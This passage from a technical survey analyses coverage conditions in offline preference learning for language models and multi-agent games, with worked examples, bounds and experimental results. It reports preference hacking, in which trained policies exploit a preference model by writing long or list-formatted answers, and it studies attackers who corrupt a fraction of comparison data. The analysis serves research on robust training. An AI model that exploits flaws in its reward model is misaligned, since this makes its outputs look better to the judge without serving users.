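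These counts assume that someone can choose which pairs to compare. Often, both responses in a record are instead drawn independently from the same behaviour policy. Since a deviation can use any response, unilateral coverage then requires the behaviour policy to give every response some probability. Every pair then also has some probability of appearing in the data, so unilateral coverage is no weaker than uniform coverage. *REBEL* (2024), which presents a training method for language models, expresses this by bounding the unilateral coefficient between C_μ and C_μ², where C_μ is the largest ratio between the probability that any policy gives a response and the probability that the data give it.

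Independent draws are not always wasteful, however. Suppose that A is the best of 100 responses. If the behaviour policy gives A half the time and splits the rest evenly among the others, each necessary pair makes up one record in 198. If it gives every response equally often, each necessary pair makes up one in 5,000. In a dataset designed only to compare A with each other response, each necessary pair would make up one in 99.

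*REBEL* assumes that the data cover every policy, and conjectures that this stronger requirement is needed when moving from rewards to general preferences. The examples above partly support the conjecture. In them, covering the equilibrium policy alone is not enough, but comparing A with each of the other responses is, even though this does not cover every pair.

### Learning with a class of preference functions

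Counting records pair by pair does not work for language models, whose prompts and responses rarely repeat, so the learner has to choose from a class of candidate preference functions. Ye and colleagues give an algorithm for this setting, Pessimistic Equilibrium Learning from Human Feedback. Nevena Lazic and Csaba Szepesvari pointed out a technical gap in the first version of the paper, so the account below follows the revised version.

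The dataset holds n comparisons, and the two responses in each can come from different behaviour policies. The learner has a finite class 𝒫 of candidate preference functions, each satisfying P(a, b) = 1 − P(b, a), and the true function P* is one of them. The game is KL-regularized with penalty weight 1/η. Ye and colleagues prove that this game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π*.

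The algorithm has three steps:

1. It finds the candidate P̂ that makes the observed labels most likely.
2. It builds a version space from every candidate whose squared differences from P̂, added up over the records, are at most log(|𝒫|/δ). Here |𝒫| is the number of candidates and δ is the tolerated probability of error.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case payoff, where the worst case is over all opponents and all candidates in the version space.

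In symbols, the third step is

π̂ = argmax over π of min over π′ of min over P in the version space of J_P(π, π′),

where J_P is the payoff, including the KL penalties, if P is the true preference function.

The limit in step 2 does not depend on the number of records. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, it is about 16.8, so a candidate in the version space can differ from P̂ by about 0.04 on a typical record when there are 10,000 records, and by about 0.004 when there are a million. The candidate can still differ by any amount on pairs that the data do not cover.

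Suppose that the class contains only the two three-response games, and ignore the KL penalty. Both games fit the records equally well, so both stay in the version space. If the learner always answers A, its worst case is a payoff of 1/4, in game 2 against an opponent that always answers C. An even mix of A and C gets at least 3/8 in both games. This is the highest guarantee possible, so the algorithm returns this mix, which has a shortfall of 1/8.

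The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*, π*) − min over π′ of J(π̂, π′) ≤ 4β √(C/n), where β² = 2 log(|𝒫|/δ).

The left side is how far the learned policy's worst-case payoff falls below the equilibrium value. When the KL penalty is negligible, this is the shortfall in the original preference game. The proof uses the same pessimistic argument as in other games, so the bound includes only the error along (π*, π′).

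C is the coverage coefficient. It is the largest value, over all opponents π′ and candidates P, of

(average over prompts of P(π*, π′) − P̂(π*, π′))² / (average over the data of (P(a, b) − P̂(a, b))²).

The denominator measures how strongly the data distinguish P from P̂. The numerator measures how much the two functions disagree when the equilibrium policy meets some opponent. C is large if two candidates nearly agree on the data but disagree about such a match. If the class contains both three-response games, C is infinite for data without A–C comparisons, because the games agree on every comparison in the data but disagree on A against C.

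Suppose that there are a million candidates, δ is 0.05, C is 100 and the target is 0.05. Then β² is about 33.6, and the theorem requires

n = 16 × 33.6 × 100 / 0.05² ≈ 21.5 million comparisons.

Increasing the class from a million candidates to a trillion would require only 1.8 times as many comparisons, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the class size. The published proof gives a constant of 2√2 instead of 4, which would halve all these figures. It is doubtful that C could be as low as 100 for a language model, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

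C is easy to interpret when there is one prompt and the class contains every possible preference table. If A is the best of 100 responses and the data compare it equally often with each of the others, C is 99. If each comparison instead draws both responses independently and uniformly at random from the 100, C is 5,000.

The logarithm is large for such an unrestricted class, however. Rounding each of the 4,950 win rates to one of 100 values gives a class whose logarithm is about 22,800. With C = 99 and the same target and δ, the theorem requires about 29 billion comparisons. The count-based lower game needs only about 656,000, because it can treat each pair separately and doesn't have to estimate the pairs without A. The theorem is useful when the class has enough structure to relate different prompts and responses, and that structure is correct.

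### Two variants and a finer measure of coverage

The appendix to Ye and colleagues' paper gives a second algorithm that subtracts a confidence width from P̂ instead of searching a version space. To compute the width at a prompt and pair, the algorithm divides each candidate's disagreement with P̂ there by a measure of their disagreement on the data, then multiplies the largest ratio by β. The width is narrow if every candidate that differs from P̂ there also differs from it on the data.

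The guarantee for this variant is

4β √(C̃/n) − (1/η) × average over prompts of KL(π*, π̂),

where KL measures how far the equilibrium policy is from the learned one. The true loss cannot be negative, so the bound also limits the distance between the two policies. C̃ is at least as large as C because it takes the worst candidate separately for each prompt, while C uses one candidate for all of them. Ye and colleagues therefore prefer the version space in theory but expect widths to be easier to approximate in practice. Their experiments test an online method rather than either offline algorithm.

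Both coefficients can make the data look worse than they are. In *Beyond Pessimism*, the equilibrium policy of a KL-regularized game assigns some probability to every response the reference policy can produce. So with an unrestricted class, C is infinite if any pair of those responses is missing from the data. But if π* gives a response one time in a thousand, misjudging how it does against one opponent can change the estimated payoff by at most 0.001.

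Ye and colleagues address this with a refined bound for the version-space algorithm, similar in form to one by Zhang and colleagues. For any opponent π′, the loss is at most

4β √(C(π′)/n) + extra(π′).

C(π′) measures coverage of π* against the opponent π′ alone. The extra term is how much higher π*'s pessimistic payoff is against π′ than against the worst opponent. The bound holds for every π′, so we can use the π′ that makes it smallest. The data may therefore cover the worst opponent poorly, as long as they give good coverage of another opponent against which π*'s pessimistic payoff is almost as low.

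Without the KL penalty, the coefficient C is infinite in the four-answer Sunday game because the data never compare answer C with answer D. The refined bound still shrinks as records accumulate, because the worst opponents for the even mix are A, B and C themselves, which the data cover well. The refined bound does not help in the three-response example. In game 1, the worst opponent for A under pessimism is C, which the data do not cover against A. The learner can use A as the comparison opponent instead, since P(A, A) is known exactly, but the extra term is then 1/2 if the missing win rate might be 0. No policy has a shortfall larger than 1/2, so the bound gives no information in that case.

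### What scalar rewards require instead

Learning from preferences is less demanding if they come from a scalar reward. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) assume that the probability of preferring one response to another increases with the difference between their rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, closely resembles the one by Ye and colleagues. It fits a reward function to the labels, keeps all the reward functions that fit almost as well, and picks the policy with the best worst case over that set.

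The algorithm evaluates a policy by its average reward minus the average reward of a reference distribution. It needs the reference because adding the same constant to every reward leaves every preference unchanged, so the data determine only differences in reward. Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of the two distributions that generated the responses as the reference. The learned policy is then guaranteed to do at least as well as that distribution, up to sampling error.

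The main guarantee needs coverage of only one target policy. If one response in each record comes from a distribution μ0 and the other from the reference, the loss against the target is at most of order

κ √(C_tr log(N_r/δ) / N).

N is the number of records, N_r measures the size of the reward class, and C_tr is the largest ratio of the target's probability of giving a response to μ0's. Suppose that in the three-response example the first response is A half the time and C half the time, and the second is always B. Then C_tr is 2 whether the target always answers A or always answers C. Ye and colleagues' coefficient is infinite for the same data and a class containing both games.

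Suppose there are 100 responses, A has the highest reward, and the data compare A only with B. Then C_tr is 1 and FREEHAND can compete with A, although the data include none of the other 98 responses. One opponent is enough because, under a scalar reward, the response that does best against one opponent also does best against every other. With general preferences, the data would need 99 pairs, because the best response can change with the opponent and a policy must hold up against all of them.

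The required number of records grows with κ², where κ measures how flat the link between rewards and preferences becomes when one response is much better than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about 5.3 if the rewards differ by at most ln 3, which corresponds to win rates between 1/4 and 3/4. If they can differ by 5, κ is about 150, and the required number of records is about 800 times larger.

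Offline learning still needs some coverage when preferences come from scalar rewards. Zhan and colleagues prove that the loss must grow with C_tr in the worst case, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a related lower bound under the Bradley–Terry model for every purely offline method. Covering the individual steps of a response is not enough in Zhan and colleagues' setting, where a response can be a sequence of actions and the annotator only compares complete sequences. If the target takes each action at most twice as often as the data does, C_tr can still reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024 over ten steps. For some such problems, they show that the loss stays above a fixed level however many comparisons the data contain.

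## What if preferences are only the feedback about another game?

Researchers use similar names for two different problems. In a preference game, the payoff is the probability that people prefer one response to another. In the other problem, several agents play an ordinary game, such as cooks sharing a kitchen, and the dataset does not show their rewards. Instead, people watch two complete plays and mark which one went better for each agent. These labels are only evidence about the hidden rewards, as in Zhan and colleagues' setting, but the goal is to find an equilibrium among the agents.

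| | Preference game | Game with preference feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Win rate of one response over another | Each agent's hidden reward |
| Players | Two, with opposed interests | Any number, with any mix of interests |
| What annotators compare | Two responses | Two complete plays by all the agents |
| Can preferences form a cycle? | Yes | Not under the Bradley–Terry model |

### Hidden rewards and many players

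Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the offline version of this second problem in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. (Natalia Zhang, the first author, is not the Zhang of Zhang, Bai and Jiang.) They study general-sum Markov games with n players and H steps, in which the players' interests may conflict, partly conflict or coincide. They replace the duality gap with the equilibrium gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.

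Each record contains two plays, τ and τ′, and one label per player. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a player's total reward in a play as the score. That score depends on every player's actions, so the learner can't infer the score of (a2, b1) from the scores of (a1, b1) and (a2, b2), even though it differs from each of them in only one player's action.

### Preferences are no easier than rewards

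Zhang and colleagues show by a reduction that single-policy coverage is still not enough. Suppose an algorithm could find equilibria from comparisons under single-policy coverage. Given ordinary offline data, which include the rewards, one could add up the rewards in each play, draw artificial comparison labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and run the algorithm on them. This would solve the ordinary problem under single-policy coverage, which Cui and Du proved impossible. The Bradley–Terry model needs average rewards, so the reduction works most directly when rewards are not random, as in the games used to prove the impossibility result.

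The paper illustrates the point with two zero-sum games, shown here with the max player choosing the row.

| Game 1 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.5 |

| Game 2 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The data contain only two pairs: (a1, b1), the equilibrium of game 1, and (a2, b2), the equilibrium of game 2. Both pairs have a payoff of 0.5 in both games, so every label is a fair coin toss. If the learner plays a1 with probability p and b1 with probability q, the gap is 1 − 0.5(p + q) in game 1 and 0.5(p + q) in game 2. The two gaps add up to 1, so one of them is at least 0.5.

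This example's data include no deviations, but the reduction also applies to Cui and Du's stronger example, where the data lack only one. The three observed pairs have the same payoffs in both games, so the labels from comparing them have the same distribution in both. The lower bound of 0.25 therefore also holds for preference data.

The reduction works in only one direction. An algorithm that succeeds with visible rewards may not succeed with preference labels, so Zhang and colleagues have to prove separately that unilateral coverage is enough.

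### Coverage in feature space

They assume a linear game with d features. The learner must estimate both rewards and transitions, and each needs its own kind of coverage. For transitions, every recorded step counts, and the width is the one that Zhong and colleagues use. For rewards, only the difference between the two plays in a record counts. If ψ(τ) lists the features of all the steps of a play, the reward matrix is

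Σ = λI + sum over records of (ψ(τ) − ψ(τ′))(ψ(τ) − ψ(τ′))ᵀ.

Comparing two plays with the same features gives no information about the reward. The uncertainty of a joint policy is the expected sum of its reward widths and transition widths over the H steps. Single-policy coverage requires this uncertainty to be small for the equilibrium, and unilateral coverage requires it to be small for every policy in which one player deviates from the equilibrium.

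The algorithm fits each player's rewards by maximum likelihood and keeps a confidence region around the fit. It then picks the joint policy with the smallest pessimistic estimate of the gap, as the strategy-wise method for games with many players does. With high probability, the equilibrium gap is at most four times the largest value, over all unilateral deviations, of the expected sum of

C_P × transition width + C_r × reward width,

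where C_P is of order dH and C_r of order √(dH), up to logarithms. The proof adds the error up over the players, so the bound should also have a factor n, which the published statement omits.

The reward term has a more serious problem. As in Zhan and colleagues' setting, comparisons reveal only differences in reward. In a 2×2 game with one feature per action pair and λ = 1, the reward width of each pair never falls below 1/2, even with unlimited comparisons of all four pairs. The bound then stays at about 4, ignoring constants and logarithms, although no player can gain more than 1. The formal lower bound has a related flaw because it assumes data that make the equilibrium's uncertainty arbitrarily small. The argument with the two games does not depend on this assumption.

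Measuring differences between policies would fix the problem. The equilibrium gap compares a player's payoff with and without a deviation, so a constant added to every reward cancels. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* defines unilateral coverage this way, requiring the feature differences in the data to cover the differences between each unilateral deviation and the policies that generated the data.

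*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) instead gives each agent its own annotator. It proves that an equilibrium under the learned rewards approaches an equilibrium under the true rewards as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the data cover every state and action relevant to each agent's role, which is closer to uniform coverage.

### What the experiments tested

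The algorithm in the theorem is too slow to run, so Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler one in four simulated environments. In Spread, agents try to occupy separate landmarks without colliding. In Reference, two agents must each reach a landmark that only the other knows. In Tag, three predators chase a faster prey. In Overcooked, two agents cook and serve dishes over 400 steps. The labels came from the Bradley–Terry formula applied to each play's standardized total reward, not from people.

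The datasets mix plays from teams of experts, teams of experts with one partly trained "rookie", teams of rookies, and teams of agents acting at random. The teams with one rookie supply the unilateral deviations. Each dataset has 38,400 plays (960 for Overcooked) and ten times as many pairs. The table gives the average test score, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Expert : one rookie : all rookies : random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
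|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.16 | −18.89 | 238.89 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.03 | −18.80 | 221.80 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −20.98 | −18.80 | 35.26 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.01 | −28.97 | 3.36 |

The results in Overcooked fit the theory best. Replacing a quarter of the plays with unilateral deviations raises the score from 35 to 222. With a second learning algorithm, the score rises from 50 to 215, although scores vary widely between runs in both cases. In Reference, the improvement comes from adding random plays, and adding unilateral data doesn't help further. In Spread, the mix of plays makes no difference. In Tag, which requires precise movement, the share of expert plays matters more than variety.

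Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they say the experiments confirm that unilateral coverage is necessary, because the trained agents cooperate in all four environments. The method maximizes the sum of their predicted rewards, and the score is the team's return rather than the equilibrium gap. The prey in Tag follows a fixed policy, so no opponent exploits a weakness. A team like this resembles a single decision-maker, for whom data on one good policy would be enough if the rewards were visible.

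A more likely explanation for the poor Pure-Expert scores is that the reward model learns little from comparisons between similar expert plays. In Reference, the mean squared error between predicted and true rewards, both standardized, is 2.33 for Pure-Expert and between 1.09 and 1.19 for the other datasets. Two unrelated signals would have an error of 2. This error does not track scores in Overcooked, where Pure-Expert has both the lowest error, 1.72, and the lowest score. The paper notes that a model can reward cooking a dish instead of serving it and still predict nearly the same totals.

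Zhang and colleagues add two techniques to address such problems. One penalizes large changes in predicted reward between neighbouring steps. A label depends only on the total reward of a play, so without the penalty a model can fit the labels by putting all the reward on the last step, which makes learning a policy harder. On the diversified data, the penalty raises the score from −22.21 to −20.82 in Spread and from −21.86 to −18.89 in Reference. It does not help in Tag, where the score is 28.88 with it and 30.77 without it, or in Overcooked, where the score is 238.89 with it and 240 without it.

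The second technique, a form of pessimism, reduces the learner's reward for actions the recorded agents were unlikely to choose. An imitation model estimates those likelihoods. In Overcooked, the score is 0 without the penalty and about 239 at the standard setting. The penalty keeps agents close to recorded behaviour, but unlike the algorithm in the theorem, it does not estimate what a player could gain by deviating.

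The method also works less well with larger teams. In Spread, the learned policy beats random play by a wide margin with four agents, but with seven agents random play does better, scoring −23.62 per agent to the learned policy's −25.48. *O-MAPL* (2025) trains the agents' policies directly from comparisons of plays, without a separate reward model.

### When someone has tampered with the data

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (AISTATS 2026) studies how much damage false records can do. An attacker inspects all m comparisons and can arbitrarily change both the plays and the labels in up to a fraction ε of them. The game is again linear, with n players and Bradley–Terry labels. The results are all theoretical.

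Under uniform coverage, the paper bounds the equilibrium gap by roughly

O(nε + n/√m).

The algorithm fits the rewards with an outlier-robust version of maximum likelihood, estimates values with similarly robust regression, and returns the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap. The first term does not shrink with more data, because the attacker's share stays the same. A linear dependence on ε is the best possible in the single-agent and two-player zero-sum cases, and the exponent on ε here is slightly below 1.

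This summary leaves out some large factors. The full theorem multiplies ε by e^H. With ten steps and one per cent corruption (ε = 0.01), e^H × ε is about 220, so the bound exceeds any possible gap. The theorem also requires m to be at least of order H^(3/2) d/ε², which is several million comparisons in the same example with 20 features.

The uniform coverage condition needs a correction. It requires the feature differences to be informative in every direction, which is impossible in a linear Markov game. The transition probabilities are linear in the features and add up to one, so some weighted sum of the features equals 1 for every state and joint action. Over a whole play, this sum adds up to the play's length, so comparing two plays of equal length can never be informative in that direction. The condition has to exclude it, which should do no harm, because changing the reward parameters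 in that direction only shifts all rewards by a constant.

Under unilateral coverage, the bound becomes

O(n√ε + n/√m + n/√T),

where T is the number of steps in an optimization the learner runs. One per cent corruption now contributes a term proportional to 0.1 instead of 0.01, and halving that term means reducing the corruption to a quarter. The reason is that the data no longer determine all the reward parameters. The learner knows only that its fitted rewards predict the recorded labels about as well as the true ones do. The paper leaves open whether √ε is the best possible. As published, this bound has no e^H factor, so for long games it can be the smaller of the two.

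The optimization searches the reward functions that fit the data for the one with the largest equilibrium gap. The learner cannot compute the gradient of the gap, so it instead uses the average feature difference between the two policies that generated the data. The paper acknowledges that this substitute is biased. It is also zero if both plays in every record come from the same policy. The paper argues that the guarantee still holds despite the bias because, under unilateral coverage, every reward function that fits the data gives nearly the same gap.

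Both algorithms search through every joint policy, which is feasible only in tiny games. The paper therefore also considers a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a joint plan at random and no player gains by deciding beforehand to ignore it. Two drivers who obey a traffic light follow such a plan. Their actions depend on each other, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each player randomizes independently.

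A learner can find this weaker equilibrium by running a standard online learning rule at each state. The gap is still of order n√ε, plus a term that shrinks as the rule runs longer. The running time includes the term (nd)^log(1/ε), so it is slightly worse than polynomial. In a one-step zero-sum game, if each player independently follows its own part of the mediator's plan, the duality gap equals the gap of the plan, so the weaker equilibrium gives an equally good guarantee.

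### What one label per play costs

Suppose a learner in a one-step game with rewards between 0 and 1 wants to estimate the difference between two joint actions' average rewards with a standard error of 0.05. If it sees the rewards, 200 records of each joint action, or 400 plays in total, are enough even in the noisiest case. If it sees only comparisons between the two, and the averages are nearly equal, it needs about 1,600 comparisons, or 3,200 plays, which is eight times as many.

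Long games can require many more comparisons, because labels carry little information about the size of the reward difference when one play is far better than the other. If total rewards differ by 10, the worse play wins about one comparison in 22,000, and estimating the difference to within 0.05 takes nearly nine million comparisons. The learner may not need the size, however. In a one-step game whose equilibrium is a single joint action, a few one-sided labels are enough to show that a deviation is bad. Sizes matter when the equilibrium is mixed, because its probabilities depend on them.

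*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of adding rewards up from the effect of turning the total into a yes-or-no label. One agent learns online, and each play is divided into k equal segments. For each segment, the learner receives either the noisy total reward or a yes-or-no label, where the probability of a yes depends on that total. With totals, the best achievable loss during learning hardly depends on k. With labels, the loss contains the factor exp(H·r/(2k)), where H is the number of steps per play and r is the largest reward per step, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this factor. For H = 20 and r = 1, the factor is about 22,000 with one label per play, 12 with four and 1.6 with 20.

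Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, prove the same contrast for linear models and find that equal segments work best in their analysis. Neither result carries over directly to comparisons, where the label depends on the difference between two totals, so two long plays with similar totals still give an informative label.

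Comparisons have the advantage of being needed only for the rewards. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a single agent first collects unlabelled plays to learn how states change, then asks people for comparisons. The number of comparisons it needs depends on the complexity of the reward function, not on the transitions. In an offline game, unlabelled plays could likewise fill gaps in the transition data, but learning the reward of a deviation would still require comparisons that include the deviation or let the learner infer its reward.

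## Do real preference datasets meet the condition, and what happens when they do not?

Preference datasets for language models probably do not meet the condition. It requires data on how the equilibrium policy performs against every possible opponent, and a language model's opponent can write any text. The published evidence is indirect because it measures distances between models instead of coverage coefficients, but those distances are very large. When coverage fails, the pessimistic method can favour responses that no annotator has seen. Researchers have responded by accepting a weaker guarantee or collecting new comparisons.

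### Every text is a deviation

A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words and parts of words) can write about 10⁴⁵ different responses only ten tokens long. An opponent could give any of them, so each is a deviation that the data would have to cover.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, defines a dataset as having global coverage with constant C if, for every prompt and every policy π, the average of π(y)/μ(y) over responses y drawn from π is at most C. Here μ(y) is the probability that the behaviour policy gives response y. For a policy that always gives y, this average is 1/μ(y), so μ(y) must be at least 1/C for every y. Because these probabilities add up to one, C must be at least the number of possible responses. With ten-token responses, C is at least 10⁴⁵. Unilateral coverage is no easier to achieve when both responses in each record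 come from the same behaviour policy.

A structured class of preference functions can reduce the coverage requirement, because Ye and colleagues' coefficient depends on how much the candidate functions disagree, not on which responses appear in the data. If every candidate treats two paraphrases alike, a comparison with one also covers the other. Coverage therefore depends on both the dataset and how well the preference model generalizes to text unlike its training data, where such models are least reliable.

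### How far apart the policies are

Ye and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the coefficient is very large in practice. The first comes from training runs that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. The average ratio between the probability that the new policy gave a response and the probability that the initial model gave it exceeded exp(25), or about 72 billion. If the loss is of order √(C/n) and C is 72 billion, a loss of 0.1 requires about 7 trillion comparisons, ignoring constants. This estimate includes only the comparisons needed to compete with one policy, not those needed to cover deviations.

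Ye and colleagues also compared two of Google's open models. They used Gemma-7B-it to generate responses to 15,000 prompts for training the smaller Gemma-2B-it, and found an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the two. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, so a typical ratio is around exp(456), or 10¹⁹⁸. They conclude that a developer is unlikely to learn the optimal policy from a dataset collected in advance.

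These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because the logarithms of the ratios add up over the tokens of a response. If the responses had 400 tokens, a KL divergence of 456 would mean that the two models' probabilities typically differed by a factor of about three per token. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows this effect in a graph-reasoning task, where a trained model's KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length. It proposes using the whole distribution of the log ratio, called the coverage profile, instead of only the mean. Neither the KL divergence nor the coverage profile can usually be estimated, because both require the probability that the data's source gives each text, which is unknown for human writers, for example. Ye and colleagues could calculate their figures because both Gemma models are public.

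A probability ratio also compares wording, while the coverage coefficient concerns preferences. Two models can phrase the same advice so differently that the ratio is enormous, even though annotators would judge the two versions alike. However, both measurements concern a single pair of models. The supremum over all opponents is at least as large, so if probability ratios are the right measure, these figures are lower bounds.

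Both figures also come from models several generations old. Newer papers have tended to define or bound coverage instead of measuring it on preference data. For example, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) requires coverage only for policies within a fixed KL distance of the reference policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* defines a similar local condition around the target policy and assumes scalar rewards.

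This is a much smaller set of policies, but a limit on KL divergence does not limit the probability ratio. Suppose a policy copies the reference policy 99 per cent of the time and otherwise gives a response to which the reference assigns a probability of exp(−100). Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.94, but the ratio for that response is about 10⁴¹. A dataset drawn from the reference policy would almost never contain that response.

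### A response that nobody has compared

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of what the pessimistic method does when a response is missing from the data. There are three responses, A, B and C. The data establish that A always beats B and contain no comparison involving C. The table shows the lowest win rate the data allow for each row's response against each column's.

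| Lowest plausible win rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

If the learner answers only A, only B, or a mix of the two, which are the responses the data cover, its guaranteed win rate is 0, because C might always beat both. It can guarantee more only by sometimes answering C, which ties with itself. If it answers A with probability a and C with probability c, its guaranteed win rate is a/2 against A and c/2 against C. The best choice is to answer A and C half the time each, which guarantees 1/4.

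So the method gives half its weight to C, a response it has no information about. If A would beat C with probability γ, a policy that always answers A beats the pessimistic policy at rate 1/4 + γ/2. (Gupta and colleagues give the rate as 1/2 + γ/2, which does not match their table.) When C is nonsense and γ is 1, this covered policy wins three times in four.

The problem gets worse as the number of unseen responses grows, and for a language model almost every possible text is unseen. With 99 unseen responses instead of one, the learner spreads its weight evenly over A and the unseen responses, so it answers A one per cent of the time and has a guaranteed win rate of 0.005. If the unseen responses are all nonsense, it loses to A 99.5 per cent of the time.

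With scalar rewards, the same dataset causes no trouble, because pessimism assigns C the lowest plausible reward and a learner that maximizes reward avoids it. In a preference game, either player can play C, so the learner has to guard against C winning when the opponent plays it and against C losing to A when the learner plays it.

The method is still working as designed. If C always beats A, a policy that always answers A loses to C every time, while the mixture of A and C wins at least a quarter of the time. The same mixture looked sensible in the earlier three-response example, where both A and C had beaten B three times in four. It looks absurd here only because we expect a randomly chosen text to be a bad answer, and a worst-case criterion does not use that expectation.

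Gupta and colleagues leave out the KL penalty in this example. A penalty for straying from the reference policy would discourage nonsense that the reference almost never writes. But the penalty does not depend on the preference data, so if the reference policy often gives C, it does not deter the learner from giving C too. Gupta and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma in ordinary training, where a weak penalty lets the policy exploit errors in the preference model and a strong one stops it from learning.

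### Competing only with covered opponents

Their remedy is to limit the opponent to policies that the data cover. The learner again keeps a version space of preference functions. A set of policies counts as covered with constant C if, for any two policies π and π′ in the set and any two functions P₁ and P₂ in the version space,

average of (P₁(a, b) − P₂(a, b))² when a comes from π and b from π′

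≤ C × average of (P₁(a, b) − P₂(a, b))² when both responses come from the behaviour policy.

The condition requires functions that nearly agree on the data to nearly agree about any match between covered policies. The set of covered policies should also contain the behaviour policy, which always satisfies the condition by itself when the constant C is at least 1. Without this requirement, the policy "always answer C" in the example would count as covered on its own, because no one disputes that response C ties with itself. The set includes every policy that gives each response at most √C times as often as the behaviour policy does. If the constant is 100, a response that makes up one per cent of the data could make up ten per cent of an opponent's answers.

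The learner then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case payoff, as before, but considers only covered opponents. Gupta and colleagues call this the restricted pessimistic Nash policy. In the example, the covered opponents can give only A and B. A policy that always answers A wins half the time against A and every time against B, so the learner chooses it and never answers C.

The guarantee is that for any covered policy π, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

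P*(π̂, π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε),

where P* is the true preference function and ε bounds the average absolute disagreement between any two functions in the version space, measured on pairs of responses from the behaviour policy. For the proof, let π_r be the equilibrium policy of the true game when both players must use covered policies. If the version space contains P*, then

P*(π̂, π)

≥ lowest P(π̂, π′) over covered π′ and candidates P

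≥ lowest P(π_r, π′) over covered π′ and candidates P

≥ lowest P*(π_r, π′) over covered π′ − error

≥ 1/2 − error.

The first two inequalities hold for the same reasons as in the earlier pessimistic proofs. The third holds because π_r and π′ are both covered, so no candidate can differ much from P* on their match. The last holds because the restricted game is still symmetric and any mixture of covered policies is also covered, so the game's value is one half. The proof leaves out the KL penalties.

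The error in the third line is at most √(C × average squared disagreement with P* on the data), which can be much smaller than the 2√(Cε) in the published statement. Suppose C is 100 and the candidates typically differ by 0.01. The squared disagreement is then 0.0001, so the error is 0.1 and the learned policy wins at least 40 per cent of the time against any covered policy. With ε = 0.01, the published lower bound on the win rate is 1/2 − 2 = −1.5, which gives no information.

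This restores the kind of guarantee that a single decision-maker gets from single-policy coverage. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), algorithms without protection against overestimation typically need data that cover every policy. Gupta and colleagues call their guarantee opportunistic because it adapts to what the data cover. A larger C allows more opponents but loosens the bound against each one.

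The drawback of the restricted method is that the policy it learns may be far from an equilibrium of the full game. Suppose that in the Sunday example the data compare only going outdoors with reading. The restricted method always answers "go outdoors", which loses to television two times in three, a shortfall of 1/6. The unrestricted method answers "go outdoors" and "television" half the time each, for a shortfall of 1/12. Hedging helps here because television, the unseen response, is as good as the others.

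In this example, television beats a policy that never suggests reading, but it is not a better answer overall because reading beats it. Under a scalar reward, an unseen response can defeat the learner only by being better than everything the learner gives, but when preferences form cycles, it can do so even if it loses to something in the dataset.

Gupta and colleagues' practical algorithm, P3O, penalizes the opponent for diverging from the behaviour policy, because searching the covered set would be infeasible for a language model. A weight α sets the importance of this divergence relative to divergence from the reference policy. The learner trains against a mixture of the behaviour policy and an average of its own past versions. A second training step adjusts the preference model to score the learner as low as possible while staying close to the original fit. A variant, PRPO, uses a Bradley–Terry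 reward model instead of a general preference model.

Gupta and colleagues tested the approach at two scales. In games with three responses, one of them rare in the data, they searched for the exact solution and found that a restricted version (α = 0.1) did consistently well, especially when the rare response almost never appeared. When the rare response was good, a method without pessimism could do better after only a little data. They also trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize posts and an 8-billion-parameter model to act as a helpful assistant, using a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, as the judge. P3O and PRPO generally beat the standard methods, DPO and REINFORCE, and DPO got worse with prolonged training. On the assistant task, a non-pessimistic Nash method matched P3O and PRPO, but its responses were about 40 to 50 per cent longer. The model trained with REINFORCE wrote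 nearly every assistant response as a list. REINFORCE summaries were also much longer than those in the data, while P3O and PRPO summaries were close to the average length of the preferred ones.

The language-model experiments provide little evidence about restricting the opponent, because Gupta and colleagues set α to 0, which leaves the unrestricted objective with KL penalties. They did this because the reference and behaviour policies were similar. The experiments therefore support pessimism combined with a KL penalty. The small games do test the restriction, but they score a policy by its worst result against covered responses, which is the quantity the restricted method is designed to maximize. On the summarization task, REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence than P3O and PRPO did, yet it was the one that exploited length. A small KL divergence thus does not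 guarantee that a policy stays where the preference model is accurate.

### Collecting new comparisons

If developers can ask for new labels, they can fill the gaps instead of working around them. Ye and colleagues' online algorithm does this in rounds. In each round it:

1. fits a preference function to all the comparisons so far and computes the equilibrium policy of the estimated game;
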